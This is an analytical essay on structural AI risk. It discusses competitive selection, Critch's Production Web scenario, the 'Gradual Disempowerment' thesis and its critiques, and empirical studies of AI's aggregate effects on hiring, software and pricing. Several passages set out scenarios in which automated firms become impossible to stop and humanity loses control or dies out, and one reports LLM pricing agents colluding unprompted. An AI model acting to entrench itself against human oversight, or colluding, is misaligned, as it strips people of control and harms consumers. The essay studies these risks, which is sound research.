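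States have also seldom disappeared since 1945, according to the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007), although about half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist. The states most at risk were those between two rivals. If a country disappeared because of its location, its disappearance is weak evidence about whether states with backward technology lose out in competition.

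Defenders of the evolutionary view can reply that competition can favour adopters even if no state dies. States can lose wealth, territory or allies, and others may learn from their losses. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other armies copied its general staff, though both losers survived. Imitation can also be faster than elimination. If 5% of the remaining non-adopters switch each period, adopters go from 10% to half of the population in about 12 periods, even if they grow no faster than anyone else.

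This reply preserves the prediction that a successful practice will spread, but it loses much of the appeal of selection because the argument again depends on how actors respond. An imitator has to notice a rival's success and decide to copy it. Imitation requires less of actors than game theory does, since they can copy a winner without understanding why it won. But they may then copy the wrong thing, as an army would if it adopted Prussian helmets, which had little to do with Prussia's victory.

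Imitation between companies also weakens selection. Boudry and Friederich note that technology companies borrow heavily from each other, which tangles the lines of descent. If every laboratory copies a new training method within months, the one that invented it has little time to outgrow the others.

### Changing what competition rewards

Regulation can change which firms selection favours without ending competition. Suppose skipping safety tests lets a firm grow 10% faster than its rivals, and a regulator introduces fines that cut its growth by 12%. Careful firms will then slowly take over, even if no firm becomes less ruthless or cares more about safety.

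Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a case where competition and safety have gone together. Passengers value safety, so airlines publicise their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also uses aviation as a model, and reports that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years under a strict regulator. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had expected competition to make it less safe.

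These cases show that competition doesn't have to erode safety. But airline customers have a strong reason to avoid careless airlines, because a crash could kill them. An AI company's customers have much less reason to punish it if its product helps them and endangers everybody else. Boudry and Friederich also mention that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well.

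Dafoe's theory suggests a further difficulty, because countries also compete. A country with strict rules might lose business and military power to one with lax rules, so selection would act on the regulations themselves. How serious this is depends on how much the rules slow a country's growth. If the two countries started with equal output, the strict one would have about 45% of their combined output after 20 years at a 1% annual growth disadvantage, and about 13% at a 10% disadvantage.

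## Accounts that begin with institutions instead of individuals

Economists and evolutionary theorists start with single actors and work out what happens to a population of them. Some writers on structural risk think this is often unnecessary. They argue that if an outcome would be much the same whatever any one actor did, the situation the actors share explains it.

### Foxes, rabbits and the counterfactual test

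Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, a risk is structural if the danger would have stayed about the same had one agent behaved differently. Clarke and Whittlestone consider the test useful in practice because many different people might set off an avalanche, for example, and a safety officer would have to stop every one of them.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel (not the Garfinkel who wrote with Dafoe about offence and defence) defended explanations of this kind in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). In his example, a fox eats a rabbit. We could explain the death by the fox's path or by the large number of foxes in the area. The fox's path explains when and where the rabbit died, but it is a poor explanation of why the rabbit died at all, because a rabbit that avoided this fox would probably have met another.

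Suppose 20 foxes hunt in a wood, and each has a 10% chance of catching the rabbit during the season. The chance that one of them catches it is 88%. Removing one fox lowers that to 86%, and removing half of them lowers it to 65%. If there were only two foxes, removing one would cut the rabbit's risk from 19% to 10%. So the defence that one actor makes little difference works best for large populations, and a race between three AI companies may depend a lot on what one of them does.

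The test can also mislead us in large populations. Among the ten million spelling-checker users in the earlier example, one user fewer would change the weekly saving by two minutes out of 20 million. The total passes the test even though it is just the sum of individual savings. It helps to ask whether other actors would make up the difference. If one of 100 fishing boats stays in harbour, the total catch falls by about 1% if the other crews fish as before, but hardly falls if they catch the fish the missing boat left behind. The other crews keep the total stable only in the second case.

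Some outcomes fail the test even though they depend on how people respond to each other. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 prevented the riot. Incentives explain why everybody else would have joined in, but the outcome still depended on that one person.

### Critch's restaurant and the Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term "RAAP" for a pattern that persists no matter who carries out the steps. One of his examples is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still gets there. He adds that it is sometimes easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

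In the post's main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and it works so well that the managers automate most of their own jobs. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, until they can operate with no input from anyone else. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to make a legal case against them, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, the firms are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to stop them. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

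Critch then changes the details. In one version, firms automate engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand more reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated firms, so stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, which Critch explains by describing competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production, whoever supplies it.

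We could also explain the ending by listing what each firm and government did. Critch thinks this explanation is compatible with one based on competitive pressure, as chemistry is with biology, but that the two suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving each firm and government a strong preference against harming people, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though Critch says researchers still need to work out what that level is.

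The three versions are much weaker evidence than three historical cases would be. Critch varies who automates first and how the banks react, but keeps the pressure strong throughout, so it isn't surprising that the stories end similarly. In the version with the banks, governments find that they can't shut the firms down without a civil war, but the story assumes that they wait that long to try. Critch acknowledges that competition is likely to work differently across industries, and that in some, firms have competed to be safer.

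### Explaining without naming the individual

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offered a more general defence in *Program Explanation* (1990). In their best-known example, a closed flask of boiling water cracks because one molecule hit the glass hard enough to break it. But the temperature of the water also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule was almost certain to break the glass. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result without being one of the electrical events that produce it. They think that, in the same way, a rise in unemployment can explain a rise in crime even if each burglar had his own reasons. They also think the individual explanation is worth having, because it contains information that the general one leaves out.

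Sally Haslanger, in *What Is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2016), applies the idea to people's positions in a society. She discusses a couple, Larry and Lisa, who are equally talented and want an equal marriage. After they have a child, Lisa gives up her job. Suppose that men where they live earn $40,000, women earn $30,000 and childcare costs $35,000. If both parents work, they have $35,000 left after paying for childcare, compared with $40,000 if Lisa stays at home and $30,000 if Larry does. The pay gap and the price of childcare explain why Lisa is the one who leaves work, rather than anything about the couple's personalities or views on marriage, and most couples in the same position would probably do the same.

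An explanation like this still makes a weak assumption about what individuals want, namely that couples care about having another $5,000. If Lisa loved her job and Larry hated his, they might decide that the money didn't matter.

### The demand for mechanisms

Sociologists such as Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg argue that a link between two social conditions explains little until we know the mechanism that connects them. Coleman made a similar complaint about Weber's missing last step. Jackson and Pettit can reply that we already understand why the flask cracked, and that knowing which molecule cracked it would add very little.

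That seems right about explaining a crack that has already happened, but predicting one is harder. We know that boiling water can crack a closed flask either from seeing it happen or from physicists' calculations of how hard the molecules hit the glass. Likewise, an insurance company can use records of many thousands of houses to predict roughly how many in a city will burn down next year, without knowing how any of the fires will start.

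Nobody has a similar record of economies that stopped needing people. Writers who claim that such an economy would turn out badly, no matter what any one actor did, therefore have to offer a mechanism as evidence, even if Jackson and Pettit are right that an explanation can do without one.

The mechanism needn't identify individuals. We can know that a house will stay warm all winter without knowing who installed the heating, as long as we know that it comes on when the temperature drops and is powerful enough for the coldest night. Critch's control loop is a mechanism of this kind. The post describes the direction of the pressure, but not whether it is stronger than opposing forces such as laws, strikes and customers who go elsewhere.

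### How institutions might stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed argument of this sort about whole publics in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start with institutions and ask why these serve people as well as they do. Their answer is partly that people steer institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly that institutions have always needed human work and thought. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

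AI could weaken institutions' dependence on people in three areas. In the economy, AI replaces workers, so people earn less and companies have less reason to produce what people want. In culture, AI systems create more of the stories, arguments and companionship that people consume. Until now, a set of ideas that made its followers unable to work or survive tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas. In politics, a state that gets its revenue from AI and can police its territory with machines has less need for its citizens' consent.

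Suppose a general strike would cost a government 60 of every 100 it raises in tax. The government would then be better off making concessions worth up to 60 than letting the strike go ahead. If AI takes over most of the work, the same strike might cost it only 10. Citizens can still strike, so in that sense they have the same affordance as before, but the government has much less incentive to listen to them.

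The three changes then reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own institutions, and perhaps die out, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Different steps of the argument rely on quite different kinds of support.

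| Step | What supports it | What the paper leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace staff with AI | Individual choice, because AI is cheaper or better | Which jobs people would still want a person to do |
| Companies that keep people in charge lose ground | Selection | How much slower those companies would grow |
| People turn to culture made by AI | Individual choice | Whether they would also choose ideas that harm them |
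| Harmful ideas survive more easily | Selection among ideas | How strongly a human audience would select against them |
| States that need citizens less also serve them less | Officials' incentives, and a comparison with states that live off oil | Whether strong laws and courts would prevent it |
| The three areas reinforce each other | Examples of influence between them | How strong that influence is |
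| The loss is worldwide and permanent | Mostly assertion | Why no country or later generation could reverse it |

Some of these gaps matter more than others. The claim that companies will replace staff when AI is cheaper is plausible, and most critics accept it. The argument depends much more on the claim about reinforcement, because reinforcement turns several separate problems into one that people can't escape.

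Reinforcement alone doesn't imply a runaway process, though. Suppose AI directly reduces people's influence by 10 points in each area, and for every point they lose in one area, they lose a further 0.3 points in each of the other two. The losses stop growing at 25 points in each area, which is serious but not total. If the spillover is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the losses keep growing until people have no influence left. If people also fight back and regain 0.4 points for every point they lose, the loss in each area settles at 12.5 points with the weaker spillover and 25 with the stronger one. Kulveit and colleagues give no such figures, which would be very hard to estimate.

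*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts instead with how individuals use language models. It treats users as disempowered if relying on a model distorts their picture of reality, or leads them to value judgements or actions that aren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Such competition is a plausible way for one person's reliance on AI to put pressure on another, but it is a forecast, and a count of disempowered users couldn't confirm it.

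### Would removing competition be enough?

*The Veto Variable* (2026) interprets Kulveit and colleagues' argument as one about competitive selection, and claims that a single AI system could produce the same result without competitors. An AI with the correct goal of looking after people's welfare might still find it worthwhile to leave them with formal authority but no real influence. The paper treats the existence of two independent routes to this state as evidence that we should worry about the state itself rather than either route.

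If this is right, reducing competition would not remove the danger. But having two routes to an outcome doesn't make it likely if both routes are unlikely. If each had a 5% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would still be less than 10%. The reading also leaves out part of the original argument, since managers may replace staff to save money even if no rival forces them to.

### Owners, voters and kings

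*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but income from capital still goes to the people who own the companies. Governments could also tax AI companies heavily and share out the money. The post concludes that an extreme concentration of power among a few people is more likely. It guesses that total disempowerment would be ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, if developers had learned to make AI do what they want.

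Kulveit replied in the comments that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of control over the money and now has almost none, though officials still collect it in his name. Another commenter objected that the monarchy's loss of power was more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift, since Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and James II lost his throne.

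The objection applies well to the start of the process, since few kings gave up power without a threat. But later kings kept the title, the palaces and the signature on every law while other people made the decisions. The example is therefore reasonable evidence that formal power can outlast real power, but it does little to show that people with real power will lose it without noticing.

Property also depends on a state that enforces it. A co-author of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lived on dividends, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. The co-author also noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way at the time to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Such restrictions are a better argument that power will become concentrated among people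 than that it will pass to AI, because they also exclude most AI systems.

Owners who want to stay in control may also fall behind those who don't. Suppose cautious owners check what their AI systems do and earn 5% a year, while other owners leave everything to AI and earn 10%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the cautious owners will be 2.7 times richer after 20 years, but their share of the total will have fallen from a half to 28%. Whether they have lost power depends on what they want to buy. They can afford far more bread than before, but they may be outbid for land or political influence.

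The debate about culture is similar. The critique argues that if people still have most of the money, companies will still make the culture that people want. Kulveit objects that culture largely determines what people want. He mentions people in India and Pakistan who have hardly any money but influence political discussion among rich Americans through anonymous accounts. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, makes the same objection to economic solutions in general. It accepts that giving everyone an AI to represent their interests would help, but argues that it wouldn't be enough.

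A commenter on the critique is more hopeful, pointing out that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, partly because nobody on their own side was as witty. With advanced AI, even a group that controlled 1% of the systems might produce content about as engaging as everybody else's, and people might choose whatever they found more appealing. This seems plausible if people see both kinds of content, though the content's appeal would matter less if a few companies decided what appeared on everyone's screen.

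### Could people agree to stop?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts most of the incentives but argues that people would intervene to counter them. It says that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that perhaps a few dozen people control them. These people deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where their choices were leading. Because the process is gradual, they would also have time to learn from its early stages.

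This objection is compatible with the counterfactual test. No single company may be able to stop the process, but a handful acting together might, so an outcome can be structural without being inevitable. Unanimous agreement becomes much less likely as the group grows. If each leader independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, five leaders will all agree 59% of the time, but 20 will do so only 12% of the time. A law doesn't require every company's agreement, because it can bind those that would have refused.

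The same post then tries to make the best case against its own view. It describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs and hundreds of influential people who distrust each other. Each country would want to inspect the other's AI before relying on its promises, but neither would allow an inspection that might give away secrets. Products that flatter their users would sell better than products that warn them. The writer finds this story more convincing than expected, but still thinks it unlikely that culture would change so much. A co-author of the original paper adds that cooperation itself creates disputes because there is often no obvious way to divide the gains. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.

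In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it would be much harder to stop people from using AI than to pause its development. A pause requires the cooperation of the few organisations that can build the most advanced systems. Restricting use would mean persuading or forcing millions of firms and individuals to turn down a tool that helps them. This is a serious problem for any plan to keep people in their jobs, but less so for taxes on AI companies, which would redistribute some of the profits while still letting firms use AI.

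Ordinary people might resist too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the danger but none that would slow it. They treat the public almost as onlookers, and mention conflict mainly to suggest that a state with AI security forces could suppress a revolution. As examples of resistance, Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects the process to vary between countries, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions.

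This is a fair criticism of an argument that predicts one result for the whole world. The historical cases are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Luddites' employers also still needed workers. A movement that began after AI had taken over most jobs would have less to bargain with, which is the change that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

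*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on giving AI agents a corporate form, replies to the argument about disempowerment that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that a government would keep obeying voters once it no longer needed their work and taxes. Oil states provide some evidence about that, because many can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, and many are not democracies. Norway is an important exception. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, it may matter a great deal whether voters settle who controls the money before the government stops needing their taxes.

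## Cases where the individual effect and the wider effect were both measured

Nobody can yet test a forecast that governments will stop needing people, but for some smaller changes researchers have measured both what a technology did for one actor and what happened once many had it. The wider effect was smaller than the individual effect in software, where AI tools led developers to write far more code but people hardly used more new software. It was larger in petrol retail, where pricing programs did little for a station whose local rivals had none, but a lot for stations whose rivals had them too. It had the opposite sign for TikTok, which students wanted money to give up themselves but would have paid to remove from their whole campus. In hiring, one applicant's gain seems to have been mostly another's loss.

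### The missing intercept

Experiments on AI at work usually give a tool to some people and compare them with others who don't have it. For example, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. As with the job applicants earlier, this figure is only a difference between two groups, so it leaves out anything the assistant changed equally for both, such as how long everybody waited for a colleague to check their work.

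Economists call this problem the missing intercept. If output is plotted against use of the tool, the experiment measures the slope of the line. It can't detect a change that raises or lowers everyone's output by the same amount, because that moves the whole line without changing its slope.

In April 2023, the job platform Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes a cover letter for any job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. Workers who got the button began sending letters that matched the job post more closely. Their chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5%, compared with workers who didn't get it. The callback result is fragile, because it disappears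 if the two groups' callback rates would have diverged slightly without the button.

Even if the 0.38-point estimate is correct, we can't tell from it whether workers with the button gained anything. These workers sent 85% of all applications. Suppose 7% of applications used to get a callback, and employers made the same number of callbacks as before. A gap of 0.38 points then means that the rate rose to 7.06% for workers with the button and fell to 6.68% for the rest. Most of the apparent benefit would be a loss to people who never had the button. If employers had made more callbacks instead, the rates might have been 7.38% and 7%, with the same 0.38-point gap.

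The totals suggest the first possibility is closer to the truth. Cui, Dias and Ye found no visible change in the share of jobs for which employers interviewed somebody, hired somebody or received finished work. Wages didn't change either.

### Cover letters as a signal

Before the button was introduced, a closely tailored letter made a callback more likely. Afterwards this link weakened by 52%, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputations on the platform. Employers who had hired on the platform in the previous three months discounted tailored letters more than newcomers did.

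The link also weakened by 36% for letters that workers wrote without the button. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but anyone who still wrote a careful letter without AI now benefited less from it, like the careful spellers in the earlier example. The button helped weak writers most, so letters became more alike and employers learned less from them.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform over a longer period, using 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024. They had a language model score the letters on things like whether the writer had evidently read the job post. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as lowering her price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024 this had fallen to about $15.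 Scores also varied more by then, so the value of one more point on the 18-point scale fell more steeply, from about $9 to about $3.

Good letters had been useful to employers because they took effort, and workers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. When workers used the platform's AI tool, a better letter no longer indicated more effort. Among letters written with the tool, those that took workers longer scored lower on average.

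Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removing the cover letters. Without the letters, employers in the model hire workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when applicants can compete only on price and reputation. Wages fall by 5%, but the total value of the market to workers and employers falls by only 1%. Most of the change is in who gets hired, so a study of the average worker or the total number of jobs would miss it.

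The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, because it treats letters as worthless, while real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. Galdin and Silbert also had to infer workers' ability from their bids and the effort they put into applying, so an error in the model of how workers make those choices would carry over into the 19% and 14% figures.

### More code, but not more use

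*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

The study covered three generations of coding tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that do tasks alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (packaged versions of a program). The increase shrank similarly from one stage to the next for the two earlier generations.

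| What developers produced each week | Rise with autocomplete | Rise with agents working alongside them |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Every stage after the first needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. A developer with eight times as much code still has to check it, fit it together and decide whether it is ready. Demirer and colleagues fitted a formula to the autocomplete figures and found that code and human effort combine in nearly fixed proportions, so more code adds little without more effort. According to that formula, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did the later stages as before. Autocomplete had already raised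 releases by about that much. Agents raised them further because they also help with some of the later stages.

These losses occur between writing code and finishing a program, so they don't measure what happens when many developers use AI at once. Demirer and colleagues studied that using app stores. Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than those of earlier months. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new products also didn't increase in Google's store or the store for Chrome browser extensions.

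Perhaps many of the extra apps are bad. Or perhaps people have limited time to try new apps, in which case one developer with AI could still win more users, but mostly from other developers. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also conclude that the extra apps are, on the whole, not reaching users in meaningful numbers, which seems a little too strong. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still grow, from 8,400 to 11,200. An app that a dentist makes for her own practice may be very useful without getting ten ratings. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

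### A company that doubled its output

At one mid-sized software company, developers' individual gains added up to a gain for the whole firm, at least by the measure it had chosen, the number of pull requests completed. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double that number within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

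Output hardly changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working longer accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing a larger share of the changes than people were. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, although developers can reverse only the mistakes they notice. Reviewing is also one way colleagues learn each other's code, and a loss of that knowledge wouldn't show up in the reversal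 rate.

He and colleagues also faced the missing intercept problem. Their strictest comparison removes changes shared by all developers in the same month. Given how much developers actually used AI, it puts output at about 1.5 times its earlier level, while the company's output per developer nearly doubled. The rest of the increase might come from AI helping everyone at once, for example through faster automated reviews, or from something unrelated to AI, and the comparison can't separate the two.

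The developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and the company set no limit on spending. The results are therefore closer to an upper bound than to what a typical firm could expect.

### Petrol stations and their rivals

In 2017, German petrol stations gained access to software that sets prices by learning from sales, costs and competitors' prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

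Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adopting algorithmic pricing raised fuel stations' margins by about 15% on average. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all of them had adopted it, compared with areas where none had. If a station used to earn 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add about €1.30 to the cost of filling a 40-litre tank. An earlier draft by Assad found the same pattern but a smaller rise, with margins up 28% where both of two stations had adopted and unchanged where only one had.

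Suppose a regulator had tested the software by giving it to one of the two stations in each of 500 towns. The trial would probably have found no effect on margins, and the regulator might have approved the software for everyone. Assad and colleagues could detect the wider effect because Germany has many small local markets, in which none, some or all of the stations had adopted the software.

The likely explanation is that the software made price cuts less profitable. Once every station in an area had adopted it, stations were more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. An owner who expects her rival to match a cut within minutes has little reason to make one, so prices can stay high without any agreement. Better demand forecasts might also raise margins, but they should have raised them at stations without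 local competitors too.

The main weakness is that the researchers didn't know which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a jump in the number of daily price changes, and classed about a fifth of stations as adopters. Stations also chose whether to adopt, and some may have done so because their margins were already changing. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. This works only if the brands weren't doing something else at the same time that raised margins.

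In Sweden, only a handful of stations used AI to set prices between 2021 and 2023, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it. That is compatible with the German finding that a lone adopter gains little, but there were too few adopters to show what would happen if all the stations in a town used AI.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how much more they charged. The German software had to learn from data on a particular market, whereas a shop could set up a general language model to choose its prices in an afternoon. But the main experiments had only two sellers,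 and prices might stay lower in a market with many.

### Products that users wish nobody had

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which apps that benefited each user individually made the group worse off. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would accept, or pay, to go without TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might carry out a deal at a randomly chosen price, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

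| Who leaves the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only this student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| This student, while the researchers also ask the others on campus to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Every participant on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

If we count a campus without TikTok as zero, these answers put the average user at −$24 now, since she would pay $24 for that. If she alone quit, she would lose another $55 and be at −$79. So she keeps using TikTok, even though she would prefer that nobody on campus had it. The two firms that rushed out untested products were in a similar position.

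Multiplying one person's gain by the number of people would give a total gain when the actual total is a loss, as with the spectators who all stood up. The full study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), likewise finds that the two platforms make students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the harm to non-users is included.

The experiment also found that students valued TikTok less when they expected others to leave. This makes using it a strategic complement, a property that economic models usually have to assume. Many of the users who wished the platforms didn't exist said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. By comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, which is not a social app.

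The case is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average value is close to zero and only 46% of users value the platform negatively. Four weeks without an app may appeal to students as a break, even if they wouldn't want to lose it for good. Students also share a campus and a social life, so the pressure to join is probably stronger for them than for a 50-year-old who uses TikTok to watch cooking videos.

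### Hulten's theorem and national productivity

Economists who forecast AI's effect on a whole country often rely on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem's conditions, if an industry becomes slightly more productive, the productivity of the whole economy rises by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP.

Suppose a country's only final product is bread, worth 100 a year, and its millers sell flour worth 40 to its bakers. If the millers become 1% more productive, the country's output rises by 0.4%, and if the bakers do, it rises by 1%. An economist can calculate these gains without tracing how the mills and bakeries affect each other, because the prices they charge already reflect those effects.

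In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu calculated AI's effect on productivity across the economy from its effect on individual tasks. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, or 4.6% of all work. He also estimated that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

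The result depends heavily on those inputs, which come from research on much weaker AI. If firms used AI for the entire 20% and saved 30% on it, the same calculation would give 6%. The theorem also assumes that AI only makes existing work cheaper, so the calculation leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

Hulten's rule is accurate only for small changes, and some of the changes in software have been enormous. Suppose a firm has 100 people, half writing code and half reviewing it, and every piece of code needs one review. If writing becomes 1% more productive and people can switch jobs, output rises by 0.5%, as the rule predicts. If writing becomes ten times as productive, the rule predicts a rise of 450%, but output rises by only 82%, because about 91 of the 100 people now have to review. If nobody can switch jobs, output doesn't rise at all. As Demirer and colleagues mention,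 David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi extended the rule in 2019 to cases where it matters how easily one input can replace another.

The theorem also assumes competitive markets in which prices reflect every cost and benefit. That isn't true of the German petrol stations, whose higher margins came from drivers, or of TikTok, whose users make non-users worse off. Acemoglu recognised this problem and used early results from Bursztyn's group to illustrate how AI products could raise GDP while making people worse off.

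By late 2026, it was still unclear from national statistics how much AI was adding to productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Construction adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses the data centres to work more efficiently, so the 0.3% is weak evidence for or against Acemoglu's forecast.

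Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason for the delay in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Deciding whether a product is worth releasing is more open-ended than testing whether code runs.

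The two software studies support different conclusions on this. At the company that doubled its output, developers had all the AI they wanted, yet the gain took ten months and grew with each developer's experience. It was concentrated in the company's newer code and barely present in its oldest code. This supports Kapoor and his co-authors. But among GitHub developers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits declined, then levelled off, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. These developers had been practising for months, so the timing suggests that the better model caused the rise.

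Both findings could be right if they describe different stages of the work. A better model can increase code output within weeks, but reviewing and releasing the code depend on how a firm organises its staff. In that case, Kapoor and his co-authors' argument is most convincing for the stages that still need a person. Agents have been taking over more of these stages with each generation.
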